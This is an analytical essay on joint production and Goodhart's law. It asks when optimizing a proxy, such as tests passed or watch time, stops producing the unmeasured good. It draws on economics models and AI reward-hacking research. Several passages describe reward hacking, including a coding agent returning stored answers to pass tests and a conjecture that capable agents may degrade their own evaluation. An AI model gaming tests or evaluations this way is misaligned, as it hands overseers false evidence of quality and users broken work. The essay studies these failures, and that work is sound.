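# Joint production of measured and unmeasured goods, and when optimizing the measure separates them

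## What joint production is, and how it can link a measure to what it leaves out

Joint production is the economists' term for an activity that yields two or more goods at once. It matters when people pursue a number in place of what they want, because the activity that raises the number often produces what they want as well. A software team cannot run its program on every possible input, so it writes a set of tests and counts how many the program passes. The ordinary way to pass them is to write correct code, which also works on inputs that nobody tested. A video platform cannot directly observe whether viewers are glad they watched, so it tracks engagement, meaning how long they watch, what they click, and whether they return. The ordinary way to hold viewers is to make a good video, which also leaves them satisfied.

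A proxy is a quantity that someone measures and optimizes in place of everything they want, such as tests passed or minutes watched. An omitted good is something they want that the proxy does not measure, such as correct behaviour on untested inputs or viewer satisfaction. The shared activity, such as writing correct code or making a good video, produces both. The two are coupled as long as raising the proxy also raises the omitted good, and decoupled once it no longer does.

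### Wool and mutton

Economists first developed the idea for goods with prices. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, John Stuart Mill described commodities with a joint cost of production. One operation yields both, and the producer would have to spend the same amount to make either one even if nobody wanted the other. His clearest example was coal gas and coke, the solid fuel left after the gas is removed from coal. He considered mutton and wool an example only "in a more partial sense".

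Under fixed proportions, an activity yields its goods in a ratio the producer cannot change. A gasworks owner who cared only about gas would still produce coke in step with it, so a proxy that counted only one of the two goods would do as well as a measure of both. Under variable proportions, the producer can change the ratio. Sheep farmers can shift the mix of wool and mutton through breed, feed and age at slaughter, so the two goods are only partly linked. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), thought that very few joint products cost exactly as much together as one of them would alone. When foreign wool came into England, breeders crossed and selected their sheep for heavy carcasses at an early age and accepted somewhat worse wool in return.

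Suppose a farmer's buyers pay only for meat, so wool is the omitted good. Marshall allowed one exception to the rule that producers adjust the mix of joint products. If a by-product has no value and costs nothing to remove, nobody has a reason to change its amount, so an omitted good of this kind continues to be produced. But if the good uses up feed, time or care, or someone has to pay to get rid of it, a producer optimizing the proxy has a reason to make less of it.

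Removing fleeces costs money. The magazine Country Life, in *British wool is booming, but where are all the sheep?*, reported that the price offered to British farmers had for a time not covered the cost of shearing. It also cited a National Sheep Association estimate that the United Kingdom has at least 500,000 sheep of breeds that shed their coats and produce no wool for the market. In Australia, shedding breeds make up 3.77 million of 51.06 million breeding ewes, or 7%, compared with 63% for Merinos, the main wool breed, according to the *Sheep Producers Intentions Survey* (2026) from MLA, the national meat and livestock body. So breeders can separate the two goods, but most Australian farmers have not. This offers little reassurance about omitted goods in general, because Merino wool has its own price, while an omitted good by definition adds nothing to the proxy.

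Unpriced goods raise the same issue in farm policy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has studied landscape, biodiversity and rural employment as things that farms supply alongside food. In *The Multifunctionality of Agriculture*, Carmel Cahill defines production as joint if a change in the supply of one good affects the supply of the others. Cahill also asks how far the link depends on the farming system, and what it would cost to change. Cattle on mountain pastures yield milk and maintain a landscape that people value, whereas cattle in lowland feedlots yield food but generally no such landscape. Farm work and farm output are also linked, since production needs labour, yet in most developed countries agricultural employment fell as output rose, mainly because of new technology and the consolidation of farms. The same two goods can therefore be coupled under one method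 of production and not under another.

### Three structures behind a correlation

In past records, programs that pass more tests tend to be more correct, and videos that hold viewers tend to please them. At least three different arrangements produce this kind of correlation, and the conditions under which it disappears are different for each.

A measured good can be linked to an unmeasured one through joint production, in which a single activity produces both, as raising sheep produces wool and mutton. Neither output need cause the other. For example, research, scripting and editing make a video that people keep watching and are glad to have seen. The link fails if the maker changes the proportions of the two outputs, say by moving hours from the substance of the video to its first ten seconds, or switches to another activity that keeps people watching but doesn't leave them glad they did.

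Joint production can still link a measure to what it leaves out when the correlation between them weakens. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) consider a regulator who pushes the shared cause of a metric and a goal to its maximum. Any remaining relation between the two then comes only from the error terms, the part of each that the shared cause does not explain. If every video maker worked as hard as possible, differences in watch time would reflect luck and taste and be a poor guide to differences in satisfaction, but viewers would still have better videos than before. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), a mathematical treatment of proxies, treats correlation as only a first check and focuses on what happens to the goal itself.

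In a second arrangement, the omitted good itself produces the proxy. Correct code computes the right answer, so its output matches the expected output and the test reports a pass. Engagement works partly this way, since a viewer who enjoyed one video comes back for the next. The link fails only if someone can produce a later step in this sequence without producing the omitted good. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes the grades, which raises the metric without teaching anyone anything. Where no such shortcut exists, or where it is harder than doing the work, people who want the proxy have to produce the good to get it.

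Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make the point exact with a company that screens job applicants by their open-source contributions, meaning code they have published for anyone to use. If contributing builds skill, applicants who respond by contributing more become better engineers. If skill merely leads people to contribute, padding the record improves nobody. It would be tempting to conclude that a score must rest on causes of skill and never on its consequences, but their worked example shows otherwise. Let *X* be a feature that feeds into skill (practice, for instance), let skill be *Y* = *X* + noise, and let contributions be *Z* = *Y* + noise. The score depends on *Z* alone. Applicants can change both *x* and *z*, at a cost of

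½(*C*₁₁*a*ₓ² + 2*C*₁₂*a*ₓ*a*_z + *C*₂₂*a*_z²),

where *a*ₓ and *a*_z are the changes they make and the units are such that *C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂² = 1. An applicant who weighs score against cost changes *x* by −*C*₁₂, and average skill moves by that same amount. A negative *C*₁₂ means that changing practice and contributions together costs less than changing contributions alone, and then a score built on a mere consequence of skill raises skill. At zero, applicants only pad. A positive *C*₁₂ makes them worse engineers. The causal diagram is the same in all three cases, so the diagram alone cannot settle whether the link holds; costs come into it too.

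In the third and weakest arrangement, two goods occurred together in past data, but producing one does not yield the other. Suppose careful programmers have always both passed their tests and written clear documentation. Carefulness is a common cause of both, but unlike the sheep farmer's flock, it need not increase under pressure on the proxy. If a manager starts paying by tests passed, the same people may pass more tests and write thinner documentation. This link can fail without any new technique, simply because people begin to act on the proxy or because different people do the work. Punctuality may be a real case, since Miller and colleagues point to evidence that rewarding it does not raise productivity, though it plausibly could.

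Past data will not always show which arrangement applies. Miller and colleagues prove that any procedure for designing scores that reliably bring improvement must also solve a causal inference problem. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, distinguish three causal structures of their own, including the hidden common cause, and conclude that a learner that ignores the structure can end up with a proxy at odds with the goal. The running examples also mix the arrangements. A video holds its audience partly because the audience is satisfied, partly because the same editing both keeps people watching and satisfies them, and perhaps partly because the people who made long-watched videos in the past happened to be good at their subject.

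### Proxy-only activity, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A proxy-only activity raises the proxy without raising the omitted good, or while reducing it. A programmer can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers, so that it passes every test and fails on all other inputs. A video maker can promise an answer in the title and hold it back until the final minute, so that viewers keep watching but leave annoyed. Miller and colleagues use "gaming" for the general case, in which the score changes without a change in the underlying quality.

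A single job can include both shared and proxy-only activity. The essay *Constructing Goodhart* retells the story of Soviet nail factories whose superiors judged them by the number of nails they made, and which produced masses of tiny, useless ones. In the essay's simplified version, the value of the output depends on the nails' number, size and strength. If size and strength stay constant, making more nails adds value. But a manager who controls all three can raise the count by making the nails smaller.

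What happens next is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He first wrote in 1975 that a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control an outcome. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", drops the important qualifier "tend". *Constructing Goodhart* argues that for a generic proxy and goal, no such effect appears without substantial further assumptions. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of failure.

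*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a prediction rule to unmanipulated data and publishes it. Later applicants then inflate their inputs at a known cost. This inflation is proxy-only activity because it does not change the true outcome. If the cost rises with the square of the inflation, the prediction error is inversely proportional to the cost parameter, so halving that parameter doubles the error. The model has no shared activity to link the measured and unmeasured goods, so it describes only how large the error becomes once applicants use the proxy-only route.

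The corresponding term in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, is reward hacking. It means raising the proxy in a way that fails or harms the goal it stands for. A standard example is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies, or rules for acting, in opposite orders.

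Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and omits the kitchen, it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the owner. If it rewards only the attic, it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the bedroom and kitchen. They prove that when the system may choose any policy, including randomized ones, every proxy apart from trivial cases allows such a reversal, so almost any real proxy is hackable in their sense. That establishes only that some change in policy raises the proxy and lowers the true value. Whether a given system makes such a change depends on where it starts and how it searches, and they leave open when a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimization.

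### Four senses of optimization pressure

Optimization pressure means how hard someone pursues the proxy, and people use the phrase for at least four different things.

Optimizing the measure can mean putting more effort into the same activities. A farmer who doubles the flock without changing the breed gets twice the wool and twice the mutton. A programmer who spends another week making a program correct will probably get it to pass more tests and leave fewer faults that the tests don't catch. This kind of effort also increases the unmeasured good, as long as the mix of activities stays the same.

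Optimization can also mean selecting among more outputs, as when a team asks a coding model for a hundred programs and keeps the one that passes the most tests, or a platform picks from a larger stock of videos. Selection draws on the base policy, which is how the system behaves before anyone optimizes it against the proxy, so it cannot pick a trick that the base policy never produces. But a trick that the base policy produces once in a hundred attempts will appear in most batches of a hundred. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that selection can spoil a proxy even when nobody intervenes in the causes behind it.

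More training changes the system itself. Each step makes whatever scored well more likely next time, so both rare tricks and careful work can become common. Skalse and colleagues describe this kind of optimization as a search through a sequence of policies that tends towards higher proxy reward, with no guarantee of reaching the best one. They cite experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while before the true reward suddenly collapsed.

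Finally, the search for new methods expands what a person or system can do. Breeders did this when they developed sheep that shed their wool. In an experiment that Skalse and colleagues mention, a simulated running animal called the Half-Cheetah learned to cartwheel and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. Search loosens the link between the measure and what it leaves out when it finds an easier proxy-only activity. It can just as well tighten the link by making the shared activity easier, as when a better debugging technique means that correct code takes less work to produce.

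Real cases combine these kinds of pressure. A bonus for passing tests may first make programmers work longer and only later lead them to look for shortcuts, and a training run involves both repetition and discovery. So "more pressure" is too vague to predict anything from. Whether a particular proxy stays linked to the omitted good depends on the kind of pressure and how much of it there is.

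## Theory: models in which goods compete, and what joint production changes

Formal arguments that optimizing an incomplete proxy does harm usually assume scarcity, meaning that resources used for the measured goods are taken from the unmeasured ones. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) builds a model of this kind, which later authors have taken up. Its first theorem uses the scarcity assumption at a single step. That step fails when one activity produces the measured and unmeasured goods together, but it holds again once the producer has a more productive way to raise the measured good alone.

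### A model in which every good competes

In the model, a person cares about several features of the world, called attributes, and their utility *U* is continuous and rises with each one. A state *s* is a list of attribute values. Because resources are finite, only states with *F*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *F* is a continuous function that rises strictly whenever any one attribute rises. Each attribute also has a lower bound. A machine receives a proxy that rises with some attributes and does not depend on the rest, and it moves through possible states until the proxy approaches its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about the path it takes.

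Their Theorem 1 is that if this process settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the machine could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, which does not depend on that attribute. This would reduce *F* and create slack in the resource limit. Since *F* is continuous, the machine could then raise a measured attribute a little without breaking the limit. That would raise the proxy, so the original state could not have had the highest proxy value.

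Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the resulting state need not be bad. Their Theorem 2 guarantees harm under two conditions. The first is that, ignoring the lower bounds, the set of states with *F*(*s*) ≤ 0 and utility of at least *u* is compact for every *u*. Compact means closed and bounded, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. The second is that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. Under both conditions, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually reduces utility to *u* or below, however low a *u* one picks. The converse also holds: if low enough bounds always lead to this result, the sets must be compact.

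Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimizes the proxy, utility first rises, then levels off and falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find an eventual loss in utility for every pair of attributes they try as the proxy.

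With lower bounds of zero, the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two attributes are zero, for a total of 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with all four at 5. Maximizing the proxy therefore leaves a platform that starts at 2, 2, 6 and 6 worse off, since its total was 16, but leaves one that starts at 1, 1, 5 and 5 better off, since its total was 12. The example cannot show an unlimited loss, because that would require lower bounds below zero, where the sum of squares no longer rises with each attribute as the model requires. It also assumes that diversity and revenue draw on the same budget of attention, which may not hold on a real platform.

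### Where joint production blocks the proof

Suppose a video maker has *T* hours, and each hour spent on the shared activity of making a good video yields *a* units of the proxy and *b* units of the omitted good. After *t* hours, the proxy is *p* = *at* and the omitted good is *q* = *bt*. If the maker cannot get rid of either one separately, the possible states lie on a straight line from (0, 0) to (*aT*, *bT*). The maker can only have less of the omitted good by working less, and each unit less of it also reduces the proxy by *a*/*b* units. Maximizing the proxy therefore also maximizes the omitted good.

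Now let the maker throw the omitted good away at no cost. The possible states fill a rectangle, with *p* anywhere from 0 to *aT* and *q* anywhere from 0 to *bT*. Start at the top right corner, where both are at their maximum, and try the proof of Theorem 1. Lowering *q* frees nothing, because the same hours produced both goods and the maker still needs all of them for *p*. In symbols, the limit is

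*F*(*p*, *q*) = max(*p*/*a*, *q*/*b*) − *T* ≤ 0,

and at the corner this function does not fall when *q* falls alone. No continuous, strictly increasing function could describe the rectangle, since the proof would then lead to a point outside it.

Every state on the right-hand edge of the rectangle, from *q* = 0 to *q* = *bT*, has the same proxy value, so optimizing the proxy neither lowers the omitted good nor protects it. Its level depends on things outside the proxy, such as habit, carelessness, or the effort that even free disposal takes.

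One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study is an "efficient" machine, which changes no attribute more than it needs to for a given gain in the proxy. On the rectangle, such a machine would never reduce the omitted good below its starting level. But it would also throw away any extra of that good that came with further work, because an increase counts as a change too.

Economists who model pollution had the same difficulty with a single resource limit. Førsund (2021), in *Performance measurement and joint production of intended and unintended outputs*, shows that if such a limit rises with every output, then for given inputs, more of one output means less of another. He also shows that this trade-off is real only if producers can move inputs between outputs. He takes three types of production from the economist Ragnar Frisch. In assorted production, the producer can assign inputs to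 one output or another, as a farmer does when choosing which crop to plant in a field. In technical jointness, the producer cannot do this but can change the mix of outputs by using different inputs, as Marshall's sheep breeders did. In extreme jointness, the outputs come in fixed proportions. Førsund writes about unwanted outputs, smoke and waste, but his point about the form of the limit applies equally to goods. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model describes assorted production.

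Technical jointness gives a result in between. Suppose a video maker divides 40 hours between research, *r*, and polishing the opening, *h*. Watch time is √*r* + √*h*, and viewer satisfaction is √*r*. Spending all 40 hours on research maximizes satisfaction, but splitting them evenly maximizes watch time and lowers satisfaction from √40 to √20, a drop of 29%. Under Theorem 1, satisfaction would drop to zero. Here it stays above zero because cutting research below 20 hours would also reduce watch time.

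### Adding a proxy-only activity

Return to fixed proportions and add a second activity, such as writing misleading titles, which yields *c* units of the proxy per hour and none of the omitted good. If *c* is less than *a*, the maker has no use for it and the rectangle stays as it was. If *c* is greater than *a*, a maker who spends *t* hours on the shared activity and the rest on titles gets

*p* = *at* + *c*(*T* − *t*) and *q* = *bt*, so that *p* = *cT* − ((*c* − *a*)/*b*)*q*.

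The right-hand edge of the rectangle now slopes. The maker gains (*c* − *a*)/*b* units of the proxy for each unit of the omitted good given up, and the proxy is highest at *q* = 0, as Theorem 1 predicts.

With numbers, let an hour of good work bring 20 hours of viewing and 30 satisfied viewers, and let the maker have 40 hours. Good work alone brings 800 hours of viewing and 1,200 satisfied viewers. If an hour of misleading titles brings 50 hours of viewing, spending all the time on them brings 2,000 hours of viewing and no satisfied viewers. In between, the maker gains one hour of viewing for each satisfied viewer lost. The viewers, the total working time and what anyone values are the same as before; only the list of available methods has changed. Whether two goods compete is therefore partly a fact about technique. (In practice a new method also has to be found and may carry risks, which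 affects how cheap it must be before anyone switches.)

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a related result for proxies that include every attribute but weigh them wrongly. The result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of possible states from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. In the limit of strong optimization, some proxy of this kind is certain to keep utility at or below a given level if and only if some state on the frontier has utility that low. In their example, a restaurant that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could end up serving the most meals possible with no satisfaction.

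The rectangle's frontier is a single point, the corner with the most of both goods, so any proxy that gives each good some weight selects that corner. Along the right-hand edge, where the measured good is constant, even a very small weight on the omitted good is enough. Once misleading titles are available, a very small weight is no longer enough. In the example above, the proxy would have to give each satisfied viewer more weight than an hour of viewing.

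Cross and colleagues call regions that rule out harm in this way "sturdy", and consider them unnatural. That seems right if the region includes every method anyone could use, since a single productive activity that produces only the proxy gives the frontier a slope. A producer who knows only a few methods may face a sturdy region for a long time. Nothing in the mathematics makes competition between products the normal case, and *Production of More Than One Product*, a textbook chapter on production economics, lists competitive products alongside complementary, supplementary and joint ones.

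### When paying for one task changes effort on another

So far there has been a fixed stock of hours. Workers can also choose how hard to work, and the question then is what effort costs them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employee who chooses efforts *t*₁ and *t*₂ on two tasks, at a personal cost *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The employer can measure only the first task and pays *α*₁ per unit of it. The employee does some of the second task anyway, since some work is enjoyable. Effort on each task rises until its marginal cost equals its pay, so *C*₁ = *α*₁ and *C*₂ = 0, where the subscripts denote derivatives. Differentiating these two conditions gives

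∂*t*₂/∂*α*₁ = −*C*₁₂ / (*C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂²).

The denominator is positive when the cost function is strictly convex, so the effect of higher pay for the measured task depends on the sign of *C*₁₂, the cross-derivative of the effort cost. If *C*₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, meaning that effort on one "increases the marginal cost of effort on another" (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, 2026), and higher pay for the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one. If *C*₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, and higher pay for the measured task increases effort on the unmeasured one. Miller and colleagues' hiring example follows the same rule.

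Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to teachers, with basic skills as the measured task and higher-order thinking as the unmeasured one. The best pay rate for basic skills is higher when the two are complements and lower when they are substitutes. It can be negative if the unmeasured task is valuable enough and competes strongly with the measured one. If the two are perfect substitutes and the school wants some of both, the best rate is zero, because any reward for basic skills would draw all the teacher's effort away from higher-order thinking. Much of the article then focuses on the case in which only the total amount of attention matters to the employee, so the tasks compete by assumption.

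A shared activity pulls the other way, and a small extension of their model shows how the two forces combine. Let a teacher give *s* units of effort to lessons that build both test skills and reasoning, *d* to drilling test questions and *v* to open discussion. Test skills are *s* + *d* and reasoning is *s* + *v*. Measure all three as changes from what the teacher would do without any bonus, and let their cost be

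½(*s*² + *d*² + *v*²) + ½*m*(*s* + *d* + *v*)²,

where *m* is the extent to which effort on one thing makes effort on everything else more tiring. If the school pays *α* per unit of test skills, reasoning changes by *α*(1 − *m*)/(1 + 3*m*). When *m* is zero, each unit of pay raises reasoning by one unit and test skills by two. As *m* grows, the teacher cuts discussion, but the shared lessons more than make up for it until *m* reaches 1. Above that, the same bonus lowers reasoning. So a shared activity and competition for attention can both be present in one job, and the existence of either one does not settle the sign of the effect.

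### Separate effort for each quality

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning to AI systems. An agent's output has *N* qualities, and the evaluation covers only *K* of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the qualities, and each quality depends only on the effort put into it, *qᵢ* = *gᵢ*(*eᵢ*), with diminishing returns. The agent gives some weight to the evaluation and some to what its designer wants. Wang and Huang's Proposition 1 is that the agent then puts less effort into every unevaluated quality than the best use of the same budget would, except where the best use also puts none there, and that the total value of the output is lower as a result.

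The comparison is with an ideal allocation of the same budget, so it does not imply that the omitted qualities get worse over time. For example, if each quality equals a constant times the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent always divides its budget in the same proportions. Doubling the budget then raises every quality by 41%, including those that are not evaluated. If greater optimization pressure means more effort, it still produces more of the omitted qualities in this model, but less than the ideal allocation would.

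Wang and Huang say that no alignment researcher should find their axioms deniable, and conclude that reward hacking is structural and cannot be patched away. But they also assume that each quality takes separate effort, which rules out joint production. They introduce this assumption after the axioms, as part of the production technology. In a short remark, they consider effort that improves several qualities at once. The omitted qualities may then "free-ride" on the evaluated ones, they write, which weakens the under-investment but does not remove it as long as some omitted quality is imperfectly correlated with all the evaluated ones.

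A small example tests this remark. Suppose a coding agent can put effort into making a program correct or making it fast. Evaluators measure speed and the number of tests passed, but not correctness on untested inputs, which improves with the same effort as tests passed. The three qualities matter equally, each is the square root of the effort that produces it, and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the true value. The best allocation puts 80% of the effort into correctness, because that effort improves two of the three qualities.

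| Weight of tests relative to speed in the evaluation | Share of effort on correctness |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 69% |
| 2 to 1 | 80%, the best allocation |
| 3 to 1 | 86% |

With equal weights, the remark holds, and the agent under-invests in correctness. With a weight of two on tests, the distortion disappears, although the evaluation still omits one of the three qualities. With a weight of three, the omitted quality gets more effort than is ideal, and speed, which the evaluators measure, gets too little. Adding random variation to how well the program does on untested inputs makes the correlation imperfect without changing any of these figures, so imperfect correlation does not guarantee under-investment.

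The remark is on firmer ground when an omitted quality depends on effort of its own. If clear documentation takes separate work and adds nothing to the score, Wang and Huang's original argument applies to it in full. It also matters that the coding agent in this example has no proxy-only activity. Give it a cheap way to store the expected answers, and a heavier weight on tests may simply produce more stored answers. (Wang and Huang further conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will start to degrade the evaluation itself.)

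### When losing the omitted good makes things worse

Even when goods compete, losing an omitted good is harmful only if the gain in the measured goods doesn't make up for it. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons for his view that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition is the wrong test of whether the loss is harmful.

His first objection is that compactness does not imply that utility falls. He takes two nonnegative goods, *x* and *y*, subject to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Utility is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone. The condition holds, and optimizing the proxy leads to *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it is (2, 2). The loss is limited because *y* cannot fall below 0. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only when the lower bounds on goods are low enough, and in a given case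 they may not be.

The second objection is that compactness excludes too much. It can never hold if utility cannot fall below some level, because a low enough *u* then admits every state that satisfies the resource limit, and those states extend downward forever once the lower bounds are set aside. But one can compress the utility in Neth's example to between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than which. Optimizing the proxy then does the same damage as before, even though the condition now fails.

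Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every state with the highest possible utility, at least one omitted good is above its lower bound. Together with Theorem 1, it implies that optimizing the proxy misses the best outcome. The stronger condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted good is above its lower bound today, and that every possible state with that good at its lower bound is worse than today. Together with Theorem 1, it implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. Both conditions depend only on comparisons between states, so neither needs utility to be unbounded. Neth also notes that Theorem 1 still holds if the measured good has no value of its own, which is how people often think of test scores.

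When goods are produced together, the two conditions are not enough to show that optimizing the measure causes a loss. Consider the video maker before misleading titles were available, in the version where nothing can be thrown away, and suppose that a video with no satisfied viewers is worthless. Both conditions hold from any starting point with some satisfied viewers, yet maximizing viewing leads to 1,200 satisfied viewers, the best possible outcome. Balance concerns how bad it would be to lose the omitted good. Theorem 1 addresses whether optimization leads to that loss, and it does not apply here.

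The balance conditions become informative once the maker can use misleading titles. Suppose the platform values each hour of viewing at 1 and each satisfied viewer at 2. Good work for all 40 hours is worth 3,200 and misleading titles for all 40 hours are worth 2,000, so Minimal Balance holds. If the maker has so far put in 30 hours of good work, the total is 2,400. Maximizing viewing would lower it to 2,000, so Actual Balance holds too. If the maker has put in only 20 hours, the total is 1,600, and Actual Balance fails because switching entirely to misleading titles would raise it. If the platform valued a satisfied viewer no more than an hour of viewing, Minimal Balance would also fail, since misleading titles alone would be as good as anything else the maker could do. Neth stresses that such results concern only the state in which optimization finally settles. They don't show how long the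 omitted good might keep rising before then.

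## Theory: how cheap another route to the proxy must be

A video maker whose pay depends only on viewing gives up good work once an hour spent writing misleading titles brings more viewing than an hour of good work. This rule assumes a single measure and activities that yield the same amount in every hour. If an evaluator combines several measures, good work can survive even when each measure could be raised with less effort in another way. If returns diminish, or a shortcut takes time to find, the outcome also depends on how much effort is available.

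### The cost of replacing the wanted activity

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give an exact condition for the case of several measures. In their model, an agent divides a budget of effort *B* among several activities. The evaluator cannot observe the effort and sees only certain features, such as a test mark and a homework mark. Feature *i* has the value

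*F*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(Σⱼ *α*ⱼᵢ*x*ⱼ),

where *x*ⱼ is the effort spent on activity *j*, *α*ⱼᵢ is what one unit of that effort contributes to feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ is a rising curve with constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator announces a rule that turns the features into a score, and the agent chooses the efforts that maximize it. The rule must be monotone: doing at least as well on every feature never lowers the score, and there is always some feature on which doing better raises it.

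Suppose the evaluator wants activity *j*. Take one unit of effort away from it, and find the smallest amount of effort, spread over any activities at all, that makes up the loss on every feature. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this amount the substitutability of activity *j*:

*κ*ⱼ = min Σₖ *y*ₖ, subject to Σₖ *α*ₖᵢ*y*ₖ ≥ *α*ⱼᵢ for every feature *i*, and *y*ₖ ≥ 0.

It is never more than 1, because the agent could simply put the unit back where it was.

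If *κ*ⱼ is below 1, no monotone rule gets the agent to do any of the wanted activity. An agent who did some of it could replace it with the combination that takes less effort, keep every feature at least as high, and use the effort saved to raise the score further. A more elaborate monotone formula does not help, since the argument relies only on monotonicity.

If *κ*ⱼ equals 1, a weighted sum of the features is enough to make the wanted activity the best use of the whole budget. The proof uses the duality of linear programming. The search for the cheapest replacement has a companion problem, which is to find weights that make the wanted activity earn as much as possible while no activity earns more than one point per unit of effort. Both problems have the same optimal value. So when the cheapest replacement costs a full unit, there are weights under which the wanted activity earns one point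 and nothing earns more. (The agent may be indifferent between two activities, and Kleinberg and Raghavan count that as success.)

### Studying and cheating

Their main example is a teacher who sees a test mark and a homework mark and wants students to study. Suppose a unit of studying adds 2 to each mark, a unit of cheating on the test adds 3 to the test mark alone, and a unit of copying answers adds 3 to the homework mark alone. Cheating is the better use of time for raising either mark by itself. But to match one unit of studying on both marks, a student needs 2/3 of a unit of each kind of cheating, or 4/3 units in total, which is more than the studying it would replace.

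Suppose returns are constant, and let the test count for a share *t* of the grade and homework for the rest. Studying earns 2 points per unit whatever *t* is, cheating on the test earns 3*t*, and copying homework earns 3(1 − *t*). Studying earns at least as much as either when *t* is between 1/3 and 2/3. If only the test counts, cheating on it earns 3 points per unit, so nobody studies.

If each kind of cheating adds 5 instead, 2/5 of a unit of each replaces a unit of studying, for a total of 0.8 units. To deter cheating on the test, the teacher would have to give the test a weight of 0.4 or less. Homework would then count for at least 0.6, and copying it would earn at least 3 points.

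| Marks added by a unit of cheating | Cheating needed to replace a unit of studying | Test weights that make studying optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 units | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 unit | exactly 1/2 |
| 5 | 0.8 units | none |

The analysis so far assumes one student whose abilities the teacher knows. Suppose instead that there are two students. One can add 5 to the test mark by cheating and 2.5 to the homework mark by copying, and for the other these numbers are reversed. With a weighted sum of the two marks, the first studies only if the test's weight is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the second only if it is between 0.6 and 0.8. No single weighted sum works for both, but giving each student the lower of their two marks would get both to study. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) reports a general result of this kind by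 Alon and co-authors, that when agents differ, nonlinear rules can achieve things that linear ones cannot.

### What a second measure does

In the classroom, students do better by cheating than by studying once cheating adds more than 2 per unit if only the test counts, but adding a second mark doubles that threshold to 4. More generally, if the shared activity adds *a* to each of *n* measures, and each measure has its own trick that adds *c*, people will keep doing the shared activity as long as *c* is no more than *na*. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that a restaurant review site could use this by ranking restaurants on both ratings and visits. Paying for false reviews raises only the ratings and paying for false check-ins raises only the visits, but better food raises both.

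The protection depends on each trick raising only one mark. A student who gets into the gradebook can raise both at once. If a unit of effort spent this way adds 3 to each mark, 2/3 of a unit can replace a unit of studying, so adding the second measure gives no protection.

An unwanted activity can also have joint products. Suppose two wanted activities each add 3 per unit to a different mark, and an unwanted one adds 2 per unit to both marks. The evaluator can sustain either wanted activity alone but not both together, because half a unit of each adds 1.5 to each mark, and three quarters of a unit of the unwanted activity does the same.

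How the evaluator combines the measures also matters. Ahmadi and colleagues consider a school that gives a diploma to anyone who meets any one of several criteria, so each student picks the easiest. Adding a criterion can help if it gives students an easier way to pass that involves real learning, but it can do harm if the easier way is gaming. The school can efficiently find the list of criteria that produces the most qualified graduates and no unqualified ones.

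Adding a measure of a cause can help more than adding another measure of its result. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) models features that affect one another, such as diet and cholesterol in a health score. Suppose the score gives 2 points for each unit of improvement in cholesterol, and a unit of effort improves cholesterol by 1 if spent on medication and by 0.8 if spent on diet. Medication then earns 2 points and diet 1.6. If the score also gives 1 point for the better diet itself, diet earns 2.6 and becomes the better choice.

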